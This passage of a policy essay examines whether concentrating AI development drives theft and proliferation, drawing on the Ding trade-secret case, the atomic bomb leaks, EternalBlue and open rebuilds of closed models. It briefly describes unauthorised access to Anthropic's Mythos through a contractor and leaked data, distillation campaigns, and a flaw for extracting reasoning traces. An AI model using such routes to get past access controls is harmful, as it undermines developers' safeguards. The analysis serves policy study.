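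Ladish and Brundage disagree less than the titles suggest. Ladish calls weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, and Brundage says companies can't solve it alone. Both want governments to help pay for it. Ladish's point about incentives still looks right, since the leading companies were still around level 3 in December 2026. That doesn't refute Brundage, because he was describing what a shared effort could achieve, and much of the necessary technology wasn't ready when he wrote.

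Government help with security could itself lead to centralization. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that laboratory security should be a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. If officials decided who could enter a data centre or work on a model, they would be protecting the company but also gaining influence over it.

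### The Google engineer

In the best-documented theft from an AI company, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He did not use hacking or take model weights. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

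Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

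The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, as well as an investment firm called MiraclePlus and three related entities, accusing all five of taking part in the theft or supporting it (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

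If Ding, an inept thief, could copy files from Google for almost a year despite the company's resources, a trained spy might do much better. But the case is poor evidence that concentration attracts theft, because Google was one of several companies building similar systems and Ding seems to have wanted his own business. A national project would have employed people with the same temptation, though it might have watched them more closely.

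### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos are a better test. People in a private Discord chat were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company involved in AI training.

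The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. A spokesperson said no Anthropic systems were affected, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks.

This was a failure to control who used the model, but there is no sign that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could still block the users once it found them.

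The model attracted the Discord group partly because it was secret. The group's channel existed to gather information about unreleased models, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic had just declared this one too dangerous for the public. Sharing it with even a small group of companies also gave outsiders many possible routes to it. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also thought China must already have gained access, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group had done so.

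The incident is a small example of the second chain, although the restriction still kept out nearly everyone except one small group. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, that group would have had it on the same day, along with many people who were less restrained.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is the method American officials complain about most. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA said six China-based AI companies had run large campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the White House had also accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

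These accusations have not been proven in court, and the American companies have a commercial interest in them. The best-known earlier dispute was over DeepSeek's R1, which some people suspected had been trained on outputs from OpenAI's o1. When *Nature* reviewed their paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, though its training data from the web might have contained AI-written text. Brundage, writing earlier, had seen no conclusive proof either way.

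Distillation is hard to prove by examining the finished model. Two models may give similar answers because one learned from the other, or because both learned from the same websites. A company's account records are better evidence, since they can show that someone used thousands of accounts to ask systematic questions, but outsiders seldom see them.

The effect is also uncertain. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate it, and notes that R1 was weaker than OpenAI's best models even if it did learn from them. Distillation might become cheaper if outsiders could obtain a model's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working it produces before answering. In October 2026 the security company Xint said it had found a flaw that let researchers move such traces between OpenAI's models (Townsend, 2026, in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

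Companies that compete for customers have to sell access to good models, and every sale creates an opportunity to distil them by training another model on their outputs. A secret national project that sold no access would close off this route almost completely, but rivals would then have more reason to steal its weights or target its staff.

### One rival's copy or everyone's

The effects of a theft depend largely on what the thief does with the model. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model's weights would probably guard them, because publishing them would give the same advantage to its other rivals. Soviet spies passed the design of the atomic bomb to their government, which didn't publish it. Such a theft might speed up an arms race, but it wouldn't put the model in the hands of terrorists.

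Criminals or activists might publish the weights for anyone to use. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers level 3 appropriate for the models of its time because that level is meant to stop the criminals most likely to spread stolen weights widely. A company just below level 3 is therefore close to the point where a public leak becomes a serious possibility, in addition to theft by China.

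Forethought thinks that merging AI projects into one is more likely to prevent wide proliferation than to stop theft by China. Better security would stop most thieves, who lack a major government's skill and money. China would be among the last to give up and would have the strongest reason to try harder. A merger could therefore reduce the danger from terrorists but do little about the danger from a rival state.

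Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can both help a competitor and spread a model's abilities widely. The company that does it may be competing with one American laboratory, but several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. If one of them distills a closed model and releases the result, some of that model's abilities become available to everyone, without anyone stealing a file.

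A state's copy may not stay secret either. It relies on a second set of guards, employees and contractors, any of whom could fail to protect it, and the original developer can't control how well they do their jobs. Intelligence agencies have lost dangerous software before, as the NSA did with its hacking tools.

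## State secrets that spread: the atomic bomb and the NSA's hacking tools

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was one of the most secret programmes the US government had ever run, yet it led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Some 70 years later, the NSA lost a set of its hacking tools. Both cases can test the second chain, in which concentration leads to proliferation, because in each a government had kept a dangerous capability in very few hands. Only eight other countries have the bomb today, whereas attackers around the world were using one of the NSA's tools within a month of its publication.

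### What the spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and was soon passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain later pooled its work with the much larger American project, which gave Fuchs access to that project too. By August 1944 he was at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Klaus Fuchs*. *Oscar Seborer*, an article from the laboratory, notes that Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also spied there during the war.

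By 1941, two Soviet physicists had already calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of nuclear explosive, the historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). A third, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942, according to a review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

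The same silence harmed Germany's effort. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes an American paper withheld in 1940 that showed graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the measurement themselves, got it wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

Fuchs's most useful information concerned plutonium, which the Soviet Union did not yet have. Some plutonium atoms split on their own, so if a bomb fires two pieces together as a gun would, the reaction starts too early and blows them apart with little force. Los Alamos had therefore switched to implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Fuchs passed on the problem and described the solution in detail, and Soviet scientists copied that design for their first test, in August 1949.

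How much time this saved is uncertain. Flerov thought one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises Holloway's book, says the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. That implies a saving of roughly two or three years.

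A stolen design saves time only if the lack of a design is holding the project up, and the Soviet project was also short of uranium. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough. A Soviet team had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Yulii Khariton, who led the bomb's design, said this had saved a year on their first experimental reactor. That one shipment may therefore have saved about as much time as Fuchs's spying did by some estimates. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany.

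The spies' reports also failed to make Stalin hurry. Soviet intelligence had a British report on the bomb by October 1941, but Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. It was only after Hiroshima that Stalin told his chief nuclear scientist to ask for whatever he liked. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin worried less about the bomb itself than about America being the only country that had it.

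Holloway thinks that sharing the secret would not have stopped Stalin from wanting his own bomb, though an honest conversation beforehand might have left relations less hostile. When he began his book, he roughly agreed with the physicist Niels Bohr, who hoped that sharing the secret would keep the peace, but he had changed his mind by the end.

Fuchs's motives are harder to determine because he never explained them. History Today suggests a mixture of communist loyalty and a belief that nobody should monopolise the secrets of nature. If he did act on that belief, concentration would be part of the cause of the leak, but he began spying when Britain's project was small and nobody had a monopoly.

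### From a spy ring to a British bomb

The leaks led to tighter control. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill to put atomic energy under a civilian commission. The first draft would have left basic research free and restricted only related technical information. Then, in February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Its members included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the Manhattan Project's Montreal laboratory. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section soon became "Control of Information".

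The final law, the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly everything about making or using nuclear material. This information was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had no connection with the government. Passing it on could carry the death penalty. The law made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

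Quist doesn't attribute this to the spies alone. Legislators already doubted that the existing espionage law was strong enough, and nobody could find a workable way to separate basic science from technical detail. The news from Canada reinforced those worries. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Wilson (2021) writes that restricted data might never have existed if Leslie Groves had not leaked news of the spy ring while Congress was working on the law. Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had a passion for secrecy. A well-placed official had used an alarming event to help get a policy, much as Higgs's theory would predict. Restricted data is still a legal category, so the espionage contributed to lasting control even though nobody had used the stolen information to attack.

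In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. A leak had led to tighter control, which was followed by another nuclear state. The pattern also began to repeat. Fuchs had returned to Britain and become head of theoretical physics at its atomic research centre, and his exposure in February 1950 ended what little chance remained of a joint British and American programme.

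It is much less clear that exclusion caused Britain to build the bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin did argue in 1947 that the country "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". According to *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government history blog, Prime Minister Clement Attlee had been asking President Truman for cooperation since August 1945 and had received little more than soothing replies.

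But Britain had wanted a bomb before the Americans shut it out, and in 1941 it became the first country to decide to acquire one. That year Lord Cherwell, the scientific adviser to Churchill, told Churchill that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be "completely at his mercy". The government began contingency plans for producing plutonium in September 1945, eleven months before the Atomic Energy Act. In November 1945 Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, told Parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody objected.

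Ministers had other reasons too. openDemocracy puts fear of Stalin first, since NATO did not exist yet and Britain could not count on American protection. Status also mattered. *The Nuclear Certificate*, a documentary history of British nuclear decisions, describes the British bomb as at least as much a political weapon as a military one, and Bevin wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Brown places this remark at the January 1947 meeting, but *The Nuclear Certificate* dates it to October 1946.

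The exclusion ended in 1958, when the United States and Britain resumed nuclear cooperation, but Britain kept its bombs and later bought American missiles to carry them. This doesn't clearly show whether earlier sharing would have kept Britain from building its own bombs, because by 1958 it had already paid for its programme and few governments give up a weapon they have just acquired. In 1951 Churchill had wondered whether Britain needed "the art rather than the article", meaning the ability to make bombs rather than the bombs themselves, so a sharing arrangement might have satisfied some British leaders.

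The Act probably affected how Britain got the bomb more than whether it got one. It forced Britain to build a separate programme it could barely afford and to work out for itself things the Americans already knew. With American help, Britain might well have had a bomb sooner. The events happened in the order the loop predicts, but the link between tighter control and further spread is weak.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

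Only nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built some and dismantled them, and no terrorist group has ever had one. If secrets always escaped and exclusion always provoked imitation, we would expect dozens of countries to have them by now. openDemocracy calls this limited spread a miracle, given that Britain built a bomb with 1940s technology while nearly bankrupt.

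Secrecy explains little of this, because many of the secrets got out. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedias. The government sued his magazine over the article he wrote, then dropped the case. Nobody is known to have used the article to build a hydrogen bomb.

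Materials are the better explanation. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either requires a large industrial effort. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, argued after the war for controlling nuclear materials more than knowledge. Groves tried to control both. An organisation he set up controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and Gordin says in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that this significantly hampered the Soviet project.

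That monopoly didn't last, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it. But the plants that turn it into bomb material are still expensive and hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and agreed to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear facilities. Gordin notes that no later country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project's three and a half years, even though they all knew it was possible.

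Control of materials can't fully explain why some governments have not built bombs. Japan and Germany could have built them decades ago, but they had the American protection that Britain lacked in 1947, and they accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Terrorists have no such reason for restraint, so their failure to build a bomb is stronger evidence that controlling materials works. Holloway considers the effort to stop nuclear weapons spreading "fairly successful", even though the bomb's basic secrets leaked before anyone had used it.

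### EternalBlue

The NSA's secret hacking tool EternalBlue required no physical materials because it was an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The flaw was in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. EternalBlue let an attacker run programs on a vulnerable computer without a password and without anyone clicking on anything. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

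In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. The group's identity and its source for the tools are still not publicly known. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

WannaCry appeared on 12 May. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. A British researcher limited the damage by finding a web address in the code that worked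 as an off switch. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers hid it in an update for a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug company Merck about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion and blamed the Russian military.

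The leak can't account for all of that $10 billion, because NotPetya also stole passwords from the computers it infected and used them to reach machines with the fix installed. But EternalBlue is a better case for the second chain than Fuchs. The NSA kept the flaw to itself, which both created something to steal and left everyone else's computers exposed. If it had told Microsoft years earlier, the fix would have been widely installed before the leak. Someone else might also have found the flaw in the meantime, which would have made telling Microsoft even more valuable.

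The tools may have started to spread before they were published. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese hacking group was using a version of a related NSA tool by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tool from traffic captured during an NSA attack, in which case the NSA exposed it by using it.

### What governments did next

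Neither attack led to a lasting emergency regime. In November 2017 the White House published the rules agencies use to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. A bill to write such a process into law failed. In 2018 Congress created CISA through an ordinary statute, mainly by reorganising an existing office. Prosecutors charged North Korean and Russian hackers, and the Treasury imposed sanctions.

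Some of those sanctions did rely on an emergency power. President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign hacking in April 2015, and later presidents have kept renewing it, which fits the crisis ratchet. But he declared it two years before WannaCry. The power is also narrow, since it lets the government freeze the assets of people it holds responsible but not decide who may write or publish software.

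NotPetya did about ten times the financial damage that Casper and colleagues require to call an AI-enabled attack "major", and governments still didn't take control of hacking tools, which counts against the first chain.

There were special reasons for this. The losses fell mostly on companies and insurers, and few people outside Ukraine noticed more than a late delivery. The culprits were foreign states, so governments had someone else to punish. And the US government was badly placed to demand more control over dangerous software after losing its own. If an attacker killed thousands of people with a model published by a private company, none of these reasons would apply, so EternalBlue shows only that very expensive harm isn't enough by itself.

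### How AI compares

| | Atomic bomb | EternalBlue | Weights of a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief has to obtain | A design, then uranium or plutonium | A small file | A very large file |
| Cost of using a copy | A national industry | Almost nothing | Enough advanced chips to run it |
| How it goes out of date | Very slowly | When people install the fix | As defences and newer models improve |

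Stolen training methods are like Fuchs's drawings, because they are useless without the means to train a model. Chips are the equivalent of uranium, and they may be easier to control because a country can't find advanced chips in the ground. Stolen weights are more like EternalBlue, because someone else has already done the expensive work.

A leading model won't fit on an ordinary laptop, and a thief who wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need a data centre. But a criminal group could rent enough chips to run a few copies, and it would need far fewer people than the 600,000 who worked on the Soviet bomb. The remaining obstacle is that a cloud company might notice what it was hosting. Weights are therefore much harder to contain than the bomb and only somewhat easier to contain than an exploit.

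The third row at first looks more favourable to AI companies. A 1945 bomb would still destroy a city, but a stolen hacking model would lose its advantage within months as open models caught up, and defenders would soon have better ones. People who don't update their systems would be in danger for longer. Microsoft released its fix two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya, but many organisations still hadn't installed it when the attacks came.

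A model is also harder to patch against than an exploit. EternalBlue depended on one flaw, so once the NSA realised the exploit had been stolen, it could tell Microsoft what to fix. Someone with a stolen hacking model could keep using it to look for new flaws after defenders had fixed the earlier ones. If the model could also help someone make a biological virus, there might be no fix to distribute.

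## How closing a model prompts others to rebuild it

People who can't steal a closed model can still try to build their own, and a developer may encourage them by announcing a powerful model and then refusing to share it. Closure helped cause the spread if the refusal made them act, but it only failed to stop them if they wanted their own model anyway. It is hard to say which was true of Britain's decision to build an atomic bomb, but several groups that rebuilt closed language models have explained why they did it.

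### Two copies of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote far more fluent text than earlier models. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published smaller versions first and watched for abuse.

That August, two master's students at Brown University released their own copy of the largest version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted others to build on the model. They also thought OpenAI's delay made sense only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and if two students with no experience in language modelling could copy it, so could many others. They argued that a public copy would at least help researchers learn to detect machine-written text.

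OpenAI had not published its training text, so the students reconstructed it. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They asked OpenAI for details several times without success, and had to guess how it had filtered the pages. On most test texts, their model predicted the next word about as well as the original.

The students clearly copied GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld the full model. The work was easy because they could adapt the published code of another model, Grover, and Google gave them about $50,000 worth of computing power. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, so the copy made a model of that quality public less than three months early.

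Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built another copy of GPT-2 that spring. In *Addendum* he admitted that it was not identical to the original and that he had tested it badly, partly because some test text had got into the training data. He had planned to publish the model but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

### EleutherAI and GPT-3

A year later Leahy helped start the best-known attempt to rebuild a closed model. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but kept the weights private, and only people it approved could use the model, through OpenAI's servers. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a chat server "for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open", according to their group's website. The group soon named itself EleutherAI.

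Leahy told VentureBeat that EleutherAI began as "something of a joke". In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) describes bored people in a pandemic who had free access to Google's chips and didn't expect to get far. One contributor, Shivanshu Purohit, took an interest as "one of the salty people" still waiting for OpenAI to let them use GPT-3. The group also had more serious reasons. It thought companies had an incentive to play down the risks of their models, and it wanted outside safety researchers to be able to study large ones.

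OpenAI hadn't released its training data this time either, so the group assembled its own dataset, the Pile, and published it on New Year's Day 2021. In June 2021 it released GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. By then its code could in principle train a model as large as the full GPT-3, but the group didn't have enough chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company, had promised to provide them free in return for public thanks and published weights, but a worldwide shortage made them hard to get. EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, in February 2022 after what it called a "year-long odyssey".

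Being shut out of GPT-3 gave these volunteers a reason to start, but what they could build and when depended on who would lend them hardware.

### OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta, which had plenty of chips, introduced OPT-175B in May 2022. The model was the same size as GPT-3, performed about as well, and took 78 days to produce. In the accompanying paper, Meta's researchers complained that outsiders could use some large models through paid services but couldn't get the weights, which made the models hard to study. Meta published its smaller OPT models. It also gave more people access to GPT-3's abilities through the largest one, but kept some control over who they were by releasing it only to researchers who applied, and it barred commercial use.

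BLOOM followed in July. More than 1,000 researchers built it through BigScience, a collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated. They objected that rich companies were keeping large models to themselves. They also wanted a model that worked in many languages, so they trained BLOOM on 46. French research agencies paid about €3 million for time on a public supercomputer. Anyone could download BLOOM, subject to a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses. It was as large as GPT-3 but weaker in English.

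The language goal bears on whether keeping GPT-3 closed caused others to rebuild it. GPT-3's training text was overwhelmingly English, so publishing its weights would have addressed the complaint about access without giving speakers of other languages the model they wanted.

### LLaMA and Open-R1

In February 2023 Meta offered a newer model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for it. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*. Meta had given the weights to many people and at least one copy leaked, so nobody had to rebuild the model. The following month, Stanford researchers spent under $600 turning LLaMA into a chatbot, Alpaca, by training it on answers from an OpenAI model. They soon took their demonstration offline, partly over safety, but left instructions on GitHub for making Alpaca.

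Others rebuilt LLaMA even though its weights had already leaked. Meta's licence prohibited commercial use, so companies could not legally build products on the leaked weights. In April 2023 the company Together and several partners published RedPajama, a reconstruction of LLaMA's training data. By June two researchers at Berkeley had used it to train OpenLLaMA, which businesses could use freely and which did about as well as the original on most tests.

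Withholding parts of a model can prompt others to rebuild them even when the weights are public, as Open-R1 shows. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a paper on its methods, but not its training data or code. About a week later Hugging Face started Open-R1 to supply the missing parts, so that others could check DeepSeek's account and train similar models. The project planned first to train a small model on worked answers collected from R1, then to recreate the trial-and-error training that had taught DeepSeek's model to reason, and finally to repeat the whole process from an untuned model. In May it finished the first stage with a model that matched a small one DeepSeek had made in the same way, which was still far from rebuilding R1.

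Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### Which copies closure caused

One way to test the causal claim is to ask whether publishing whatever the developer withheld would have removed the reason for the copy.

| Withheld | What followed | Time after the original | How close it came | Would publication have removed the reason? |
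|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's largest version | OpenGPT-2 | 6 months | About equal | Yes |
| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 months | A ninth of the size, and weaker | Mostly |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 23 months | About equal | Partly |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM | Just over 2 years | Same size, weaker in English | Partly |
| LLaMA's weights | Leak | 1 week | Identical | Yes, but nobody rebuilt it |
| LLaMA's data and commercial rights | OpenLLaMA | 4 months | About equal | Yes |
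| R1's data and code | Open-R1 | 4 months, first stage only | Matched a small offshoot of R1 | Yes |

The answers in the last column are judgements based on what the groups said about themselves. A company like Meta has reasons to describe a commercial decision as a service to science. But EleutherAI's later behaviour supports its account. The group now concentrates on understanding models, and its website describes providing access to them as the work of its early years, "when almost none were public". A group that mainly wanted to own a large model would have had no reason to change its focus once others published theirs.

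But these volunteers and researchers account for only part of the spread. By April 2022 companies in the United States, Britain, Israel, South Korea and China had built at least nine models that matched or beat GPT-3. Most of the companies kept the weights private. They wanted products, prestige or, in some Chinese projects, a national capability, and they would probably have wanted these even if OpenAI had released GPT-3 openly.

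The GPT-3 paper probably hurried others into rebuilding the model. It showed that a much larger model trained on much more text could do things smaller ones couldn't, and demonstrations on social media made this hard to ignore. A developer that publicises a model while keeping it closed shows competitors what is possible and leaves them wanting it. Complete secrecy would provoke fewer people, but a company has to publicise a product to sell it.

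Falling costs also spread old capabilities whatever developers decide, because even people who don't object to a model's closure can afford to copy it. Willison (2024) reports in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy had retrained the smallest GPT-2 for $20. Later that year Karpathy retrained the largest version, which had needed about $50,000 of computing in 2019, for $672. Similarly, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the full GPT-3 on most tests less than three years after GPT-3 appeared.

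People annoyed by the closure built datasets, training software and a community that knew how to use them, all of which still existed when the next closed model appeared. They might not have built these if the first model had been open.

### How long closure delays others

If the leading developers published their best models, open versions would be available immediately. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough measure of how long keeping models closed delays open access to their capabilities, although the lag also depends on how fast everyone else would have advanced alone.

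*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures. It measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on a broad index of tests. The leading open model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

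A single release can be unusually good, so the average lag is a safer guide. In June 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put the average since January at four months, slightly longer than in October 2025. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Epoch's 2024 estimate was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap has narrowed since 2024, but it didn't keep shrinking in the first half of 2026.

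The lag is longer for hacking, which matters more here than an average over every kind of test. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI reported a range of four to seven months in July, but it used different tests, so the two results don't show that the gap grew.

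All these figures could understate how long open models take to catch up, because they count from a closed model's release, and the company may have been using it internally for months before that. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) also argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set of tests gives a false picture of how the gap has changed. Once both open and closed models can pass an old test, it no longer shows which is better.

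### What the delay is worth

The best argument for closure is that it delays copies. Withholding GPT-3 kept most outsiders from obtaining models of its quality for nearly two years, and by the time OPT-175B arrived, OpenAI had better models. The early copies were useful to study, but they didn't let anyone catch up with OpenAI.

For dangerous abilities, AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders this time. Even the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), which opposes long-term restrictions on access, accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

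The essay objects that people may use the four to seven months badly. While officials worked on keeping models away from attackers, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of CISA, the cyber defence agency. The period is also short for a hospital or water company with old software, as WannaCry showed.

Security fixes can also help attackers, because developers of open-source software often post them in public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 read such fixes for the Firefox browser, worked out what they repaired and wrote working attacks against six releases, for about $1,000 each. If defenders use a closed model to find and fix flaws faster but don't also deliver the fixes faster, attackers with open models will have more fixes to work from.

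The case against the delay is weaker for GPT-2, because the delay did little harm and the feared flood of fake news had not appeared when OpenAI released the full model. The absence of that flood could mean the caution was unnecessary or that it worked. The experience led Jack Clark, who helped plan the release and later co-founded Anthropic, to warn against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because it is so hard to predict whether and when they will happen (Willison, 2024).

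### Reactions to American restrictions in 2026

In the summer of 2026, restrictions came from the US government rather than from the companies themselves, and they provoked a political campaign at home. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry real risks, but argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

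The immediate worry was a possible ban on Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories and thought their fear of restrictions was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed within days, although most of their models are closed, and that Anthropic had not signed. In September, Mozilla's technology chief wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

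The letter is better evidence of commercial interest than of a principled reaction to closure. Many signatories sell chips, rent out computers or build products on other companies' models, and cheap open models bring business to all of them. OpenAI could sign the letter without promising to publish anything.

Foreign reactions to the June export directive, which made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, come closer to showing that closing a model prompts others to rebuild it. *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported that, the day after the order, Indian technology leaders called it a wake-up call and urged the country to develop its own AI. Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that Washington could suddenly cut off projects built on American models.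 The Stimson essay predicted that some countries would turn away from American AI, probably towards Chinese models.

These are statements and forecasts from the first few weeks, and none of them shows a government or company switching. The report from India said there had been no direct impact yet. The controls lasted only 18 days, less time than a large organisation usually needs to choose a new supplier, so any effect would appear later in contracts and budgets.

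Even a clear move towards Chinese models would be hard to attribute to the directive, because they were already much cheaper. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. National projects were also under way before June. For example, a Swiss public consortium released its own model, with its data and code, in 2025.

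The two responses would also affect proliferation differently. A company that switches to a Chinese open-weight model gives Chinese developers more influence but doesn't make any new capability available, because anyone could already download the model. A government that pays for its own model creates another group able to build advanced AI, and another set of weights that it could publish or lose.

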